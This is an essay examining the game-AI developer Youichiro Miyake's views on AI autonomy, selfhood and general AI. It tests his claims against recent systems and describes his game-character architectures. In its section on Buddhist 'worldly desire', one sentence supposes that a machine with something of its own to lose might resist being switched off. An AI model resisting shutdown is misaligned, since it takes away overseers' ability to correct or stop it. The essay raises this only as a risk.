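# Youichiro Miyake on AI autonomy, selfhood and artificial general intelligence

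## Who Miyake is and where his views are recorded

Youichiro Miyake (三宅陽一郎, also spelled "Yoichiro") is a Japanese developer of artificial intelligence for video games who also writes on philosophy. He has worked on game AI since 2004 and was lead AI architect of Square Enix's 2016 role-playing game *Final Fantasy XV*. He also wrote the "Philosophy for Artificial Intelligence" books. His public views cover what present AI lacks, how a machine might gain a self and act autonomously, and how general AI would change the relationship between people and machines.

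Miyake studied mathematics at Kyoto University, took a master's degree in physics at Osaka University and completed the doctoral course in engineering at the University of Tokyo before he started in games. The later dates come from the University of Tokyo's undated profile of him. He joined Square Enix as lead AI researcher in April 2011, became chief technology officer of Square Enix AI & Arts Alchemy in March 2020, and became general manager of Square Enix's AI division in January 2022. He also taught at Rikkyo University's graduate school of AI from April 2020 and at the University of Tokyo's Institute of Industrial Science from October 2022, as a project professor (usually a fixed-term post). He did not receive his doctorate until March 2021. Rakuten Today's *How AI fulfills gamers’ ‘fantasy’*, an interview from November 2017, says he finished it before 2004, but the writer probably mistook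 the end of the coursework for the degree.

His current posts are harder to establish. The University of Tokyo's staff page, also undated, lists him as a project professor in the field of "AI Spatiology". 三宅 (2026), *エージェントベースト・ソサエティ* ("Agent-Based Society"), slides for a Japanese government study group, still called him a project professor on 20 May 2026. By late August, the games journalist 葛西 (2026), in *なぜゲームAI開発の知見は受け継がれにくいのか？* ("Why Is Game-AI Know-How So Hard to Pass On?"), was introducing him as Miyake of Tokyo University of the Arts. GameBusiness.jp's *ゲームAI開発者・三宅陽一郎と哲学者ユク・ホイが対談！「AIと哲学」テーマのクロストークが11月5日に開催* (2026), an October notice of a public talk, gives his title there as professor of games and interactive art. Tokyo University of the Arts' *Department of Games and Interactive Arts* says the department opened in April 2026, so the two university posts may well have overlapped.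 Whether he is still at Square Enix is unclear. A GameBusiness.jp headline placed him there in June 2025, but the October 2026 notice mentions the company only in connection with games he has worked on.

### Why a game developer meets these questions

Miyake told Rakuten Today, "I wanted to make 'whole' AIs, rather than simply develop algorithms." He meant artificial life, something with a body and a mind that responds in real time to what happens around it.

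A useful comparison is a classifier, such as a program that labels photographs as cats or dogs. The label it gives one picture has no effect on which picture comes next, and a wrong label counts as one error.

Miyake compares game characters to self-driving cars because both must keep track of a changing environment and decide in time. The program controlling a wolf in a game's forest, for example, has to find out where the player is, choose whether to chase, circle or run, and move four legs over uneven ground. By the time the wolf has moved, the player has moved too, and the wolf's own step has changed what it can see. After a bad choice, the program has to continue from a worse position.

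Somebody who builds the wolf needs at least a crude answer to where the creature stops and its world begins, and why it should notice one thing and ignore another, questions that somebody who builds classifiers can put off. "We are not just making characters, but rather intelligence itself," Miyake said in the same interview. He connects this work with Descartes and with Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, the study of experience from the first-person point of view.

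That last step is large, because a game's developers made the forest and can give the wolf the player's exact position, which nobody can do for a car. Game work is convincing evidence that a character needs some loop of sensing, deciding and acting, but much weaker evidence that a loop good enough for a game would work outside one.

Game developers also judge characters by an unusual standard, which is how alive they seem. 葛西 reports a talk that Miyake gave in 2026 at CEDEC, a conference for Japanese game developers, with a Rikkyo graduate student named Kuwabara. Kuwabara showed two programs keeping a pen upright on a platform. One used a conventional control method and scored better on numerical measures. The other had learned by trial and error, through rewards, and wobbled as a person might. Kuwabara argued that the wobble is the valuable part for a game. This standard is sensible for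 entertainment, but anyone who treats game characters as evidence about real selves has to allow for it.

In the same talk Miyake complained that many university laboratories study go and shogi (Japanese chess) while very few can study the AI of digital games. He gave three reasons: few developers or teachers have built such AI, academics long looked down on research into digital games, and few games come with source code that researchers can alter. For the same reasons, few specialists are able to test his claims.

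### Five terms

Deep learning is the technique behind most of the AI now in the news. Programmers set up a network with many layers of simple units, each of which adds up its inputs, weighting some more than others, and passes on a result. In training, a computer feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times, so the network can learn to recognize a cat without anyone writing a rule for what a cat looks like. Language models are trained in much the same way, with the next fragment of a text as the right answer.

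"AI agent" usually means a program that takes in information about its surroundings, chooses an action, carries it out, and looks at the result before choosing again. Companies now mostly use the term for language models that work through a task with tools such as a web browser. Miyake uses it more narrowly in the May 2026 slides, where he defines an agent as a small AI that senses, judges and acts for itself but has only one function. He calls an AI without that single-function limit autonomous AI.

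Miyake writes "general-purpose AI" in brackets after that term, which differs slightly from common usage. Artificial general intelligence (AGI, or general AI) usually means a system that can handle the whole range of intellectual tasks a person can, including tasks nobody prepared it for. Some researchers look for human-level results across many fields and others for the ability to do most paid work, but both emphasize breadth. Miyake's definition adds self-direction, so a system that could answer any question but never acted unprompted might count as AGI under the usual definition but not under his.

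The frame problem goes back to a 1969 paper by John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, two pioneers of AI based on formal logic. Suppose a household robot has to make tea. Its program contains the rule that if the robot moves the kettle to the stove, the kettle is on the stove. The rule doesn't guarantee that the fridge stays where it was or that the window stays shut. A programmer could add a rule for each, but there would always be more to add. Logicians later found compact ways to state that everything else remains as it was.

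Philosophers took up a wider version, which is the problem of how a machine could know which facts to consider without going through all of them. A person making tea considers whether the kettle has water in it, but not what colour it is. If the kitchen smells of gas, the person notices and drops the task, even though nobody mentioned gas when giving the order. Miyake's use of "frame" is close to this wider version, because he explains the word as the setting of a problem.

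In his slides, Miyake uses "singularity" to mean a new stage in the relationship between people and AI. Most writers use the word for a point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and progress escapes human control or prediction. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the core of the reasoning behind this usual meaning in 1965. If designing machines is intellectual work, then a machine better than people at all such work could design a better machine, which could in turn design a better one.

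### The record, and how far to trust each part

Miyake argues at greater length in his books. The speaker page of the Rakuten Technology Conference (2017) lists three from 2016: the first "Philosophy for Artificial Intelligence" volume, an illustrated introduction to AI, and a guide to making game AI. A volume on Eastern philosophy followed, along with technical handbooks and a short book on "artificial intelligence" and "artificial intellect". In July 2024 the Tokyo publisher Seidosha published a collection of his essays from *Gendai Shisō*, *Eureka* and *Genron*, Japanese magazines of ideas and criticism, and from the journal of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence. An essay may be years older than the collection, which matters a good deal when its subject is what AI cannot do.

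His academic writing is narrower and firmer. A 2020 paper sets out the AI of *Final Fantasy XV*, which Killscreen's *Yuko Hasegawa pairs Yuk Hui with a game AI architect* (2026) summarises as three cooperating parts: one for the characters, one to direct the game and one to read the terrain. The paper won the society's best paper award for 2020, according to Pivot Tokyo's biography. Papers like this one and his doctoral thesis, which examiners passed in 2021, are the right place to learn how a system works, but a description of how a character picks its next move doesn't establish that the character has a self.

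Miyake speaks more loosely in interviews, which also mix his words with other people's. Those in English include the 2017 interview and a long conversation from 2023 for the website of the *Ghost in the Shell* franchise. According to the University of Tokyo's description, the 2022 Japanese book *Watashi-tachi wa AI o Shinrai dekiruka?* ("Can We Trust AI?") contains another interview, originally done for the literary magazine *Bungakukai*, and a round table with a sociologist and a linguist.

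The introduction to The Ghost in the Shell's *The Potential of Eastern AI* (2023), a conversation with Miyake, mixes his ideas with the interviewer's. The interviewer explains Miyake's contrast between "Western AI", which works top-down from words, logic and function, and "Eastern AI", which starts from bodies and relations and puts existence before function. The interviewer then adds that Western AI is heading for "an inevitable impasse". Miyake may agree, but the sentence is the interviewer's. In the part of the interview that Killscreen quotes, Miyake says more mildly that he would rather begin by "establishing a foundation as an existence", even if it serves no purpose at first. This is a preference about where to start and doesn't predict that Western AI will reach an impasse.

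Slides are the most plentiful source of Miyake's views and the hardest to interpret. *Mindfulness and AI*, which Miyake posted as miyayou (2019), accompanied a book launch. One slide places a diagram of the human mind next to one of a machine's mind, both with conscious, preconscious and unconscious parts. The labels alone don't show whether he meant this as a finding, a design or an analogy, though he may have explained this to the audience. A reader who fills in the missing reasoning is no longer reporting Miyake's views.

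The 135 government slides of 20 May 2026 deserve the most attention because they are recent, in Miyake's own words and addressed to officials. He prepared them for the third meeting of a study group on how people and digital technology should relate in future society, and much of the material is about cities. His interest in cities predates the slides. In *From Digital Game AI to Smart City*, a short undated University of Tokyo statement, he proposes using the kind of AI that oversees a whole game to protect residents from natural disasters.

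The wording in the government slides is often very firm. On one slide, Miyake writes that AI can only solve problems that humans have given it (translated from Japanese), but just above that he limits the claim to "most" AI. It is unclear which he meant, and the slides lack the surrounding text that might clarify this in a book. Elsewhere he suggests that for unskilled players a game should "generate strong enemies a little", which could mean only a few strong enemies or a few extra ones.

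Some of the material in the slides may be older than the date on the cover. Under the heading "future prospects", Miyake shows a simulation of the streets around Tokyo's Shinagawa station and cites a conference paper from December 2021. The slides are therefore good evidence of what he was willing to present to officials in May 2026, but poor evidence of when or why he came to hold those views.

Miyake's claims across all these sources fall into three kinds, and each needs a different check. Some are about present systems, such as his claim that AI cannot leave the frame of a problem. Readers can test these against what the systems do, taking into account when he made the claim. Others are about how a machine could come to have a self. No benchmark will decide these, but readers can examine his argument and consider whether the game characters he has built support it. The rest are forecasts,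 which nobody can verify in advance, but readers can specify what would have to happen, and by when, for Miyake to be right or wrong.

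## What he says present AI lacks

Miyake gives his most compact account of intelligence in a table in the government slides of May 2026, where he divides it into three elements. Intellectual ability (知的能力) covers functions such as reasoning, learning, thinking and decision-making. Subjectivity (主体性, *shutaisei*) means entering deeply into the world, establishing oneself as the starting point of action, and acting. Autonomy (自律性, *jiritsusei*) means being aware of oneself in the world and designing suitable learning within one's environment.

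The last two words don't have quite their everyday meanings here. *Shutaisei* could equally be translated as "agency", and the definition doesn't require the system to feel anything. Engineers usually call a machine autonomous if it works without a person at the controls, so a robot vacuum cleaner qualifies. Under Miyake's definition, it would also have to detect that it keeps getting stuck under the sofa and arrange its own practice to correct the problem.

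A program or animal can have much of one element and little of another. A chess program that only responds to its opponent's moves has a great deal of intellectual ability but hardly any of the other two. A cat probably has a great deal of subjectivity but little intellectual ability.

### What the scheme implies about deep learning

The criticism that deep learning lacks subjectivity is an inference from Miyake's table. He never writes it in the May slides, so it deserves less weight than the claims he makes in his own words.

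The inference is easiest to follow with the Deep Q-Network, which he covers in his teaching slides *ゲームと人工知能* ("Games and AI", 23 July 2026). DeepMind built the network in 2013 to play Atari games from the picture on the screen. It learns a function Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. In a fighting game, s would hold the fighters' positions, speeds and postures, and a would be a kick or a punch. After each action, the program receives a reward r and the new state s′. Training then moves Q(s, a) a little closer to r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the highest total reward the network now predicts from the new state, multiplied by γ. This factor is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less.

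Miyake notes on the slide that people teach the program the controls beforehand and that the score drives the learning. The program learns, which is part of intellectual ability, but people designed the learning by picking the game, the controls and the score. The program therefore clearly does not meet his definition of autonomy.

Subjectivity is harder to judge. A network that labels photographs never acts, but the Atari player acts constantly on what it sees, and Miyake gives no test for whether the player is the starting point of its actions. In another diagram in the May slides, he stacks kinds of software and writes next to them the acquisition of intellectual functions, then of subjectivity, then of autonomy. These labels seem to correspond to "intelligent applications", AI agents and autonomous AI, each with its own decade. If that reading is right, he already credits today's agents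 with some subjectivity, and many of those agents run on deep learning.

Only a modest version of the criticism therefore holds up. A trained network supplies intellectual ability, but developers have to build something around it to get the rest. Miyake would start from a body and its relations to the world, the approach The Ghost in the Shell interview presents as "Eastern AI".

### Four claims in his own words

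Miyake is much blunter about AI in general. He writes in the May slides that most AI cannot get outside the frame that people give it, while people can flexibly create and change frames. On a second version of the same slide, he adds that AI does not create its own problems and can only solve the ones people give it, and that it cannot solve even similar problems. Later in the deck, he writes that AI basically cannot respond to open problems, meaning those in which unforeseen events can occur.

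These need separate checks, because a system could excel at similar problems without ever choosing one for itself, and it could cope with surprises in a job it had no part in choosing.

### Similar problems

The claim about similar problems is the easiest to test, and it is false of the AI of 2026.

This used to be a fair complaint, because DeepMind had to train its 2013 program afresh for each Atari game, and small changes within one game could ruin a trained player. In *Schema Networks* (2017), Kansky and colleagues took a network that had learned Breakout, the game of knocking out bricks with a ball and a paddle, and moved the paddle up slightly. A person would barely notice the change, but the network's score collapsed. Miyake's July slides also cover Agent57, the 2020 DeepMind system that beat the human benchmark on the Atari games, including some, such as Montezuma's Revenge, that earlier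 programs had failed to master. It still learned each game separately.

Language models changed this because a user can describe a new problem in words and the model will attempt it without further training. The same model can correct a contract, translate a letter and find a mistake in a program. Models still sometimes make mistakes when somebody alters a familiar puzzle, so Miyake could defend the weaker claim that they are unreliable, but he says that AI cannot do it.

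Miyake makes an even stronger claim in the July slides, where he describes AI as specialised intelligence that can do only one thing. He gives five examples: a cooking robot, a cleaning robot, a navigation system, DeepMind's go program AlphaGo and IBM's Watson. He had used the same two slides seven years earlier, so they may not reflect his view of the AI of that summer. They appear with the same five examples in *人工知能を開発する側から見る人間の条件* ("The Human Condition as Seen by Those Who Develop AI"), his deck of 5 August 2019 about how to explain AI to secondary-school students.

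The description was about right in 2019. The July deck is labelled a sample curriculum, and Miyake may have kept the slides as a simple introduction for beginners. He certainly knows of newer systems, since the deck also includes F.A.C.U.L., a shooting-game companion that understands human language and talks with the player by voice. The deck's date shows that he was still willing to teach the old description in 2026, but it is poor evidence that he had checked it against current models.

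### Who sets the problem

Miyake's claims about frames and about creating problems are harder to judge, and the best test of them so far comes from mathematics. In *The Mathocalypse*, published in October 2026, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October. Subhash Khot had posed the conjecture in 2002. The release included a version of the proof for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step.

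In a network of dots joined by lines, each dot gets a colour from a fixed set. Each line has a rule that pairs off the colours, so the colour at one end determines the colour at the other. If some colouring satisfies every rule, it is easy to find by trying each colour on one dot and following the lines. The conjecture is about networks where some rules must be broken. It states that for any small numbers ε and δ, there is a number of colours at which it is NP-hard to distinguish networks where at least a fraction 1 − ε of the rules can be satisfied together from those where at most a fraction δ can. NP-hard means at least as hard as a huge family of puzzles for which nobody knows a fast method. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is also NP-hard.

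Mathematicians usually prove that a problem is hard by constructing a way to turn a problem already known to be hard into the new one, so that a fast method for the new problem would also solve the old one. The statement of the conjecture doesn't specify what to construct. Aaronson also reported that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the construction in the proof is completely new.

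The AI seems to have left only part of the frame, which covers what counts as the task, which facts are relevant and which moves are permitted. Khot's statement fixed the task and logic fixed the moves, but neither fixed which ideas were relevant. If Moshkovitz is right, the proof rests on an idea that the specialists had not had. So at least in mathematics, AI is no longer limited to the ideas people supply. Miyake also writes, in both the 2019 and the May 2026 slides, that machines are good at processing information and images, people are good at concepts and imagination, and the two are exact opposites. The proof counts against this contrast, because it is hard to describe a new construction without using the word "concept".

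Programs can also find moves that their designers did not intend. Miyake's July slides include a 2019 OpenAI experiment in which programs played hide-and-seek in a simulated space with boxes, ramps and long boards that they could move or lock in place. The players discovered six tactics, one after another. In one, the seekers climbed onto a box and rode it to the hiders' shelter. The simulation allowed this, so the seekers went outside the frame the designers had in mind without breaking the program's rules or changing the aim of the game.

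Miyake's best reply starts from that last point. He could say that the AI, however inventive, is working on a problem that people chose. Khot posed the conjecture, and people had wanted an answer for two decades. OpenAI's researchers chose hide-and-seek as the game.

A second result shows how widely this reply applies. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (October 2026) tested whether AI could choose good experiments on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them, so differences in programming skill could not decide the outcome. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts and compared Opus 5.5 with the best human attempt on each task. They found that Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as those best attempts, and that this efficiency had doubled about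 every three months since December 2025.

Choosing an experiment means setting a problem. A researcher who wonders why a network has stopped improving has to decide whether to suspect the data or the learning rate, and then think of a test that would show which is at fault. On the eight *TasteVal* tasks, Opus 5.5 did this more efficiently than the best of the experts. Taken literally, the claim that "AI does not create its own problems" is false, because AI now creates smaller problems while solving a larger one.

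The claim still holds for deciding what the larger problem should be. Opus 5.5 did not decide that those eight tasks were worth doing. But neither did the experts, who also got their tasks from Jaffe and Sherburn, so the comparison cannot show that people are better at choosing the problem.

The surviving claim also risks becoming impossible to refute. Somebody could ask a language model to list ten open questions in a field, pick the most promising and start work on it. Miyake could answer that the request still came from a person. But no machine that people build and switch on could meet that standard, and a doctoral student who took up a supervisor's suggestion might fail it too.

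His own definition of autonomy suggests a better test. A system would be given a broad responsibility and left alone for a few months, to see whether it notices what it is bad at and arranges to learn it, and whether it drops work that has become pointless and takes up something nobody mentioned. *TasteVal* comes close in one respect, because AI research is largely the design of learning, but Opus 5.5 was carrying out research tasks, not planning its own education.

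Miyake's claim that most AI cannot leave its frame also depends on which systems he counts as AI. If he includes every spam filter and route planner, the claim is obviously true but has little bearing on the strongest systems. If he means the strongest systems, the evidence refutes him on which facts are relevant, and partly on which moves are permitted, but not on the choice of task.

### The chart of closed and open problems

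In the government slides, Miyake charts problems on two axes, one from closed to open and the other from specialised to general. A closed problem has no chance events, and his examples are go, shogi and image diagnosis. A specialised situation is completely defined, such as precision assembly or finding a route. He writes that AI already surpasses people once somebody sets up a closed problem or a specialised situation, but that it basically cannot respond to open problems or general situations.

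He appears to place go, shogi, image diagnosis and document formatting in the chart's closed, specialised corner, and movement, driving, embodiment and new art at the open, general end. He also writes "precision" and "intuition" on the chart, apparently for the two ends. In later versions he separates a region where the frame is closed from one where it is not, which connects the chart to his claims about the frame. He probably means that a surprise can force whoever is solving a problem to change its setting halfway through, which does not happen in go.

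The chart also predates the wide use of language models. A version with the same axes and two regions is in the 2019 deck.

Miyake's claim about closed problems has held up well. In archive.tw's *Recent AI breakthroughs* (2026), an interview from July, a researcher says it was already clear that AI would advance rapidly on "anything with a fixed rule and easily verifiable score". That category is close to Miyake's closed problems, but he defines them by whether something unexpected can happen, while the researcher looks at whether the answer can be checked. The Unique Games Conjecture meets both criteria, since mathematics contains no accidents and Lean can check the answer. Its proof, however impressive, is therefore not evidence against Miyake's claim about open problems.

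Miyake's account of the general end of the other axis is now dated, because a language model that handles contracts, translation and programming responds to a wide range of situations that nobody completely defined in advance. That leaves open problems, and Miyake's own example of driving is the natural one to examine.

### Driving

By the end of January 2025, Waymo's taxis had driven 56.7 million miles on public roads with nobody at the wheel. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, compared the taxis' crashes with benchmarks for human drivers in the same areas. The taxis had 96% fewer injury-causing collisions with other vehicles at intersections than the human benchmarks. Chance events are common at intersections. For example, a driver may run a red light or a cyclist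 may change their mind.

Miyake might reply that Waymo has partly closed the problem, since its engineers map each area in detail before offering rides there and remote staff can give a car guidance in unclear situations. This is a reasonable explanation of Waymo's success, but the claim still fails. By his definition, a problem is open if unforeseen events can occur, and a map can't predict where a child will run into the road. If good preparation is enough to make driving "closed", then "open" comes to mean whatever AI cannot do yet.

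A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 is better evidence for his view. It put out traffic lights over a large part of the city, and some Waymo cars stopped in the road and blocked traffic. Waymo said that month that its cars treat a dead light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm, and that so many cars did this at once that the requests piled up. The cars still got through more than 7,000 dead lights that day. Waymo's engineers had foreseen a dead light but had not prepared well enough for thousands at once.

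Driverless cars therefore refute the statement that AI basically cannot respond to open problems. They are still consistent with the weaker claim that rare events make these systems need human help more often than a human driver would. Both pieces of evidence are from 2025 or earlier, and the cars of late 2026 may well do better.

Driving is also relevant to a gap that Miyake identifies elsewhere in the May slides. He divides reasoning into language reasoning and spatial reasoning, and writes "GPT, Gemini and others" under the first and a question mark under the second. He defines spatial reasoning as recognizing a space by imagining one's body in it and using that to guide action, as an animal does before it jumps. A driverless car does something similar when it calculates whether it will fit past a parked lorry before an oncoming van arrives, but only with one kind of body and on roads.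 A robot that could walk into any kitchen and find its way around the furniture would fill the gap much better.

### New art

Of Miyake's examples, "new art" is the hardest to test against evidence, because he does not define it. Image generators constantly produce new art if the term covers any picture that nobody has made before. If new art has to start a style that other artists take up, judging it would take years and much debate.

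His proposal for games suggests that he expects AI to have difficulty picking out its best work. In the May slides, people make a complete game and AI adds roughly another 20% of variations to suit each player, such as an extra dungeon floor or a new branch of the story. He warns that not everything AI generates will be interesting, and that perhaps one piece in a thousand will be a masterpiece. Players would find the best pieces by uploading their own to a server, downloading other people's and ranking them.

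## How he thinks a machine could gain a self

Miyake's proposal for giving a machine a self starts with what the machine is, before what it can do. He outlines it most fully in the slides for a University of Tokyo lecture, *人工知能の足場として哲学はいかに機能するか* ("How Does Philosophy Work as a Foothold for AI?", 2022). One slide shows two ways of making an AI. In Western AI, which Miyake calls addition, the builder collects elements and stacks them up until they work together. In Eastern AI, which he calls subtraction, the builder finds an intelligence in a "sea of chaos" and digs it out.

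### Existence before function

A developer who puts function first lists what the game needs from the wolf in the forest, writes separate modules for hunting and fleeing, and connects them. A developer who puts existence first starts with a body that gets tired and hungry in a particular forest, and hopes that hunting develops because the body needs food. That wolf might sleep through the player's whole visit. Miyake seems willing to accept that, since he would lay the foundation even if it served no purpose at first.

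If the approach worked, it would also resolve his complaint that AI cannot create its own problems, because the machine would have problems that nobody gave it, as a hungry animal does.

The Ghost in the Shell interviewer attributes to Miyake a historical explanation for calling this Eastern. On this account, Western philosophy, influenced by monotheism, tends to treat words and concepts as close to God, while Eastern philosophy treats them as illusory and passing. Someone who trusts words that much would presumably expect to build a mind out of them. In the 2022 slides, Miyake writes that Western philosophy divides things up and connects the parts by logic and cause, while Eastern philosophy trains people to reach a place where nothing is divided and then looks at how a person arises from there.

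He also draws an "Eastern view of intelligence" that includes gods, people, AI, deer, a single-celled paramecium, the virtual singer Hatsune Miku and the Tamagotchi toy, with a caption that gods dwell in everything. People who hold this view may find it easier to accept a machine as a fellow creature, but whether the machine has a self is a separate question.

### The layered mind and its Buddhist sources

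In the 2019 *Mindfulness and AI* slides, Miyake gives both humans and machines Freud's conscious, preconscious and unconscious layers. The preconscious holds whatever a person isn't thinking about but could call to mind, such as a friend's address. Information from outside crosses boundaries that Miyake labels perception, language and consciousness. He marks another boundary between intelligence and the body. Two captions, apparently for the bottom and top of the diagram, describe a mind that sees itself as one with the world and a mind that sees itself as separate from it.

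The 2022 version of the diagram shows the human unconscious as a net of language and the machine's as a net of programming language. The parallel is loose, because developers can read a program's code line by line, unlike a person's unconscious. The diagram still appears in Miyake's July 2026 teaching slides, where he adds that people and AI generally cannot understand each other but can through a game.

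Miyake also draws on three Buddhist ideas. One is consciousness-only (*yuishiki*), the theory that the world consists of consciousness. He copies a chart of eight kinds of consciousness from the Buddhist scholar Kōitsu Yokoyama. The first five are the senses, and the sixth is thinking. The eighth, the storehouse consciousness, holds the seeds from which everything else grows, and the seventh constantly clings to the eighth as "I". Beside the chart, Miyake asks whether engineers could implement the process by which cognition rises from the storehouse. He connects this process with intentionality, the phenomenologists' term for the fact that consciousness is always consciousness of something.

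This question is the closest the 2019 slides come to a research programme. A program that sorts photographs has the categories "cat" and "dog" before it sees any pictures. Miyake appears to want the division of the world into things, and into self and everything else, to arise within the system instead of being set in advance.

The second idea is worldly desire (*bonnō*), the cravings and attachments that Buddhists believe cause suffering. Buddhism tries to free people from them, but Miyake writes that he would rather put them into AI. He asks how to do this in his 2019 and 2022 decks but doesn't answer the question in either.

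In the consciousness-only chart, attachment begins with clinging to a self, so a machine with worldly desires would need something of its own to lose. An engineer would probably first suggest a reward, such as the score that trained DeepMind's Atari player, but that program has no stake in its goal. If a developer reversed the sign of the score and retrained it, it would learn to lose just as readily. A machine with something of its own to lose might also resist being switched off, a danger that Miyake doesn't raise in these slides.

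Dependent arising (*engi*) is the idea that each thing exists only through its relations with others. Miyake quotes a strong version from Toshihiko Izutsu, a Japanese scholar of Islamic and Eastern thought, in which the whole universe takes part in the existence of any single thing. Commenting on a diagram of an AI agent, Miyake describes the agent as more a self that comes into being together with its world than a thing that thinks. If so, a developer cannot finish building a mind before putting it into a world.

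He then adds a fourth source to the same diagram, the medieval Islamic mystic Ibn Arabi, who described an ascent in which a self returns to its depths and a descent in which something from those depths appears in the world. Miyake matches the ascent to the agent's intake of information and the descent to its actions. He labels the pull back towards one's own centre "mindfulness", which explains the deck's title.

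This gives a developer a goal but very little guidance on what to program. The boxes in the agent diagram come from robotics and would work the same way without the labels. The 2019 deck doesn't specify what a "seed" would be in a computer or how seeds would change a program's behavior.

### Whether "Eastern" and "Western" are fair names

The label "Eastern" doesn't match the historical origins of Miyake's own sources. He calls the Eastern method of subtraction "Bergsonian", after the French philosopher Henri Bergson. Much of what he calls the Eastern approach comes from the thinkers he lists on the body and intelligence, none of whom was Asian. They are Bergson, Husserl, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, the Russian physiologist Nikolai Bernstein, the American psychologist James Gibson and the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty.

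If Ibn Arabi counts as Eastern, monotheism can't be what separates West from East. He was a monotheist born in Spain, but Miyake equates his absolute One with the Way of the Chinese sage Laozi and with Buddhist emptiness. There is a precedent for this, since Izutsu also counted Islamic philosophy as Eastern. Not all Eastern thinkers distrusted analysis, either. The consciousness-only school divided consciousness into eight kinds, and Dignāga, the founder of Buddhist logic, came out of that school.

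The East-West division also fits poorly with the division between top-down and bottom-up design. Nakashima (2016), in *本当のAI* ("Real AI"), draws on Uexküll, Gibson and the Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana for a view of intelligence as interaction with the environment, but doesn't call it Eastern. He also classes deep learning as bottom-up and symbol processing as top-down. The Ghost in the Shell interviewer, however, puts the AI now gaining popularity, most of which is deep learning, on the top-down, Western side.

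The contrast may be more accurate as a description of what people expect from machines. Takahashi (2019) described a consensus that Christianity in the West and "techno-animism" in Japan, roughly treating machines as having spirits, explain why the two regions tell different stories about AI. Such stories can affect which machines people welcome. The interview appeared in *The East* (2023), a Ghost in the Shell special feature that presented the East as a place free of Western preconceptions about AI, which probably sharpened the contrast too. Miyake's labels are best read as names for two design approaches open to developers in any country.

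### One character at work

Miyake has built the loop between a character and its world. He described it in a February 2017 talk to a consciousness club in Tokyo, which Synced covered in *Awareness and Consciousness of Game Character in Digital Game World*. The loop is based on the agent architecture used in robotics, which has one module each for recognition, decisions and movement.

Suppose a monster appears near one of the hero's companions in *Final Fantasy XV*. The companion's sensors detect the monster, and the recognition module turns this into usable knowledge, such as the fact that an enemy is within reach, and stores it in memory. A state machine, a chart of general conditions with rules for moving between them, switches the companion to fighting. Within that state, a behaviour tree, a branching set of possible actions, selects an attack. Another system finds a place to stand by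 generating points around the monster and filtering out the bad ones. A steering system moves the body there around any obstacles, and the motion module swings the weapon. The sensors then detect the changed scene, and the process repeats.

Miyake notes in the July 2026 slides that a digital game allows about a sixtieth of a second for a decision, and that the decision needn't be the best one. GameGrin's *Bringing Life to the NPC's of Final Fantasy XV Using AI* (2018) describes the results in one game, where companions lurch forward and complain if the player brakes the car too hard, and dodge and scold the hero if a sword comes too close.

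A character also has to perceive its own body and mind, according to the abstract of the 2017 talk. According to one of the 2019 slides, the brain predicts the body's next state and compares the prediction with feedback from the body. If a foot misses a step, the two differ and the difference draws attention. This comparison seems a promising place to look for the beginnings of a self, because a system that predicts its own movements can start to distinguish what it did from what happened to it.

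In the 2022 slides, Miyake presents the self as a series of levels. At the lowest level, a body S affects an object O through an action f and gets a sensation p back. A step marked R, for representation, leads up to an image of the body, S′, and an image of the object, O′, with an action f′ and a sensation p′ between them. A further step leads to S″ and O″. The self is the whole series S, S′, S″ and so on, or in Miyake's English, "'Self' is a sequence of selfs". An object is likewise a sequence of objects.

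He illustrates the ladder with research on *Halo 2*, a shooting game in which characters can drive vehicles. He marks one arrow for moving and another for entering. The bottom rung might contain only a soldier's body and a jeep some metres apart. Higher up, the soldier is something that can sit and the jeep is something with a way in, so the character needs one direction for walking to the jeep and another for getting in.

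Elsewhere in the deck, Miyake describes the sequence as a process over time. He writes that to make a consciousness, the system has to tell or express itself. What it expresses at one moment differs from what it is. The self of the next moment absorbs that difference, and a new one arises. He borrows this idea from the French philosopher Jacques Derrida.

Both versions do without a permanent inner owner of experience, which fits the Buddhist denial of a fixed self. Another merit is that they could be built, but they may be too easy to build. A car's parking assistant has an S′ and an O′, because it keeps a model of the car's outline and of the gap it has to fit into, yet hardly anyone would say that it has a self. Miyake doesn't say how many rungs a self requires.

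Miyake's use of the agent architecture is also in tension with dependent arising. His Buddhist sources deny that the world and the intelligence are separate, but the architecture treats them as separate, as he notes on a 2019 slide.

### Orders from above

In Miyake's design for these games, each character's mind is a character AI. It works with a meta-AI, which directs the game, and a spatial AI, which analyzes the terrain.

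*Pac-Man*, from 1980, is a small example of how character AI and meta-AI divide the work. In the July 2026 slides, Miyake lists how its four monsters attack. Red targets Pac-Man's square, and pink targets a square three ahead of his mouth. Cyan aims for the point opposite red, with Pac-Man in the middle. Orange copies red from a distance but moves at random once it is within about 130 dots. These rules are very simple character AI. A timetable above them sends all four monsters to attack together for some seconds, then back to their corners to rest. Miyake treats this timetable as an early form of meta-AI.

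Newer games replace the timetable with a program that monitors the players. In *Left 4 Dead*, a 2008 zombie game that Miyake also covers, the director estimates how tense the players are and adds enemies until the tension passes a target. It holds the peak for three to five seconds, then reduces the number of enemies and keeps it low for 30 to 45 seconds.

Spatial AI finds routes and good positions, and its data can include what objects are for. On one slide, a lever is labelled with the information that pulling it opens a door, so the character doesn't have to discover this. Miyake equates such labels with Gibson's "affordances", the possibilities for action that an animal perceives in its surroundings, although no designer has labelled those surroundings for the animal.

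In his doctoral thesis, Miyake requires a character to keep its autonomy while carrying out the meta-AI's orders. His solution is a set of "AI modes". Every character has the same state machine at its top level, so the meta-AI can give them all the same order, and each carries it out according to its own abilities. For example, a soldier and a wolf could both receive an order to attack and do so in very different ways.

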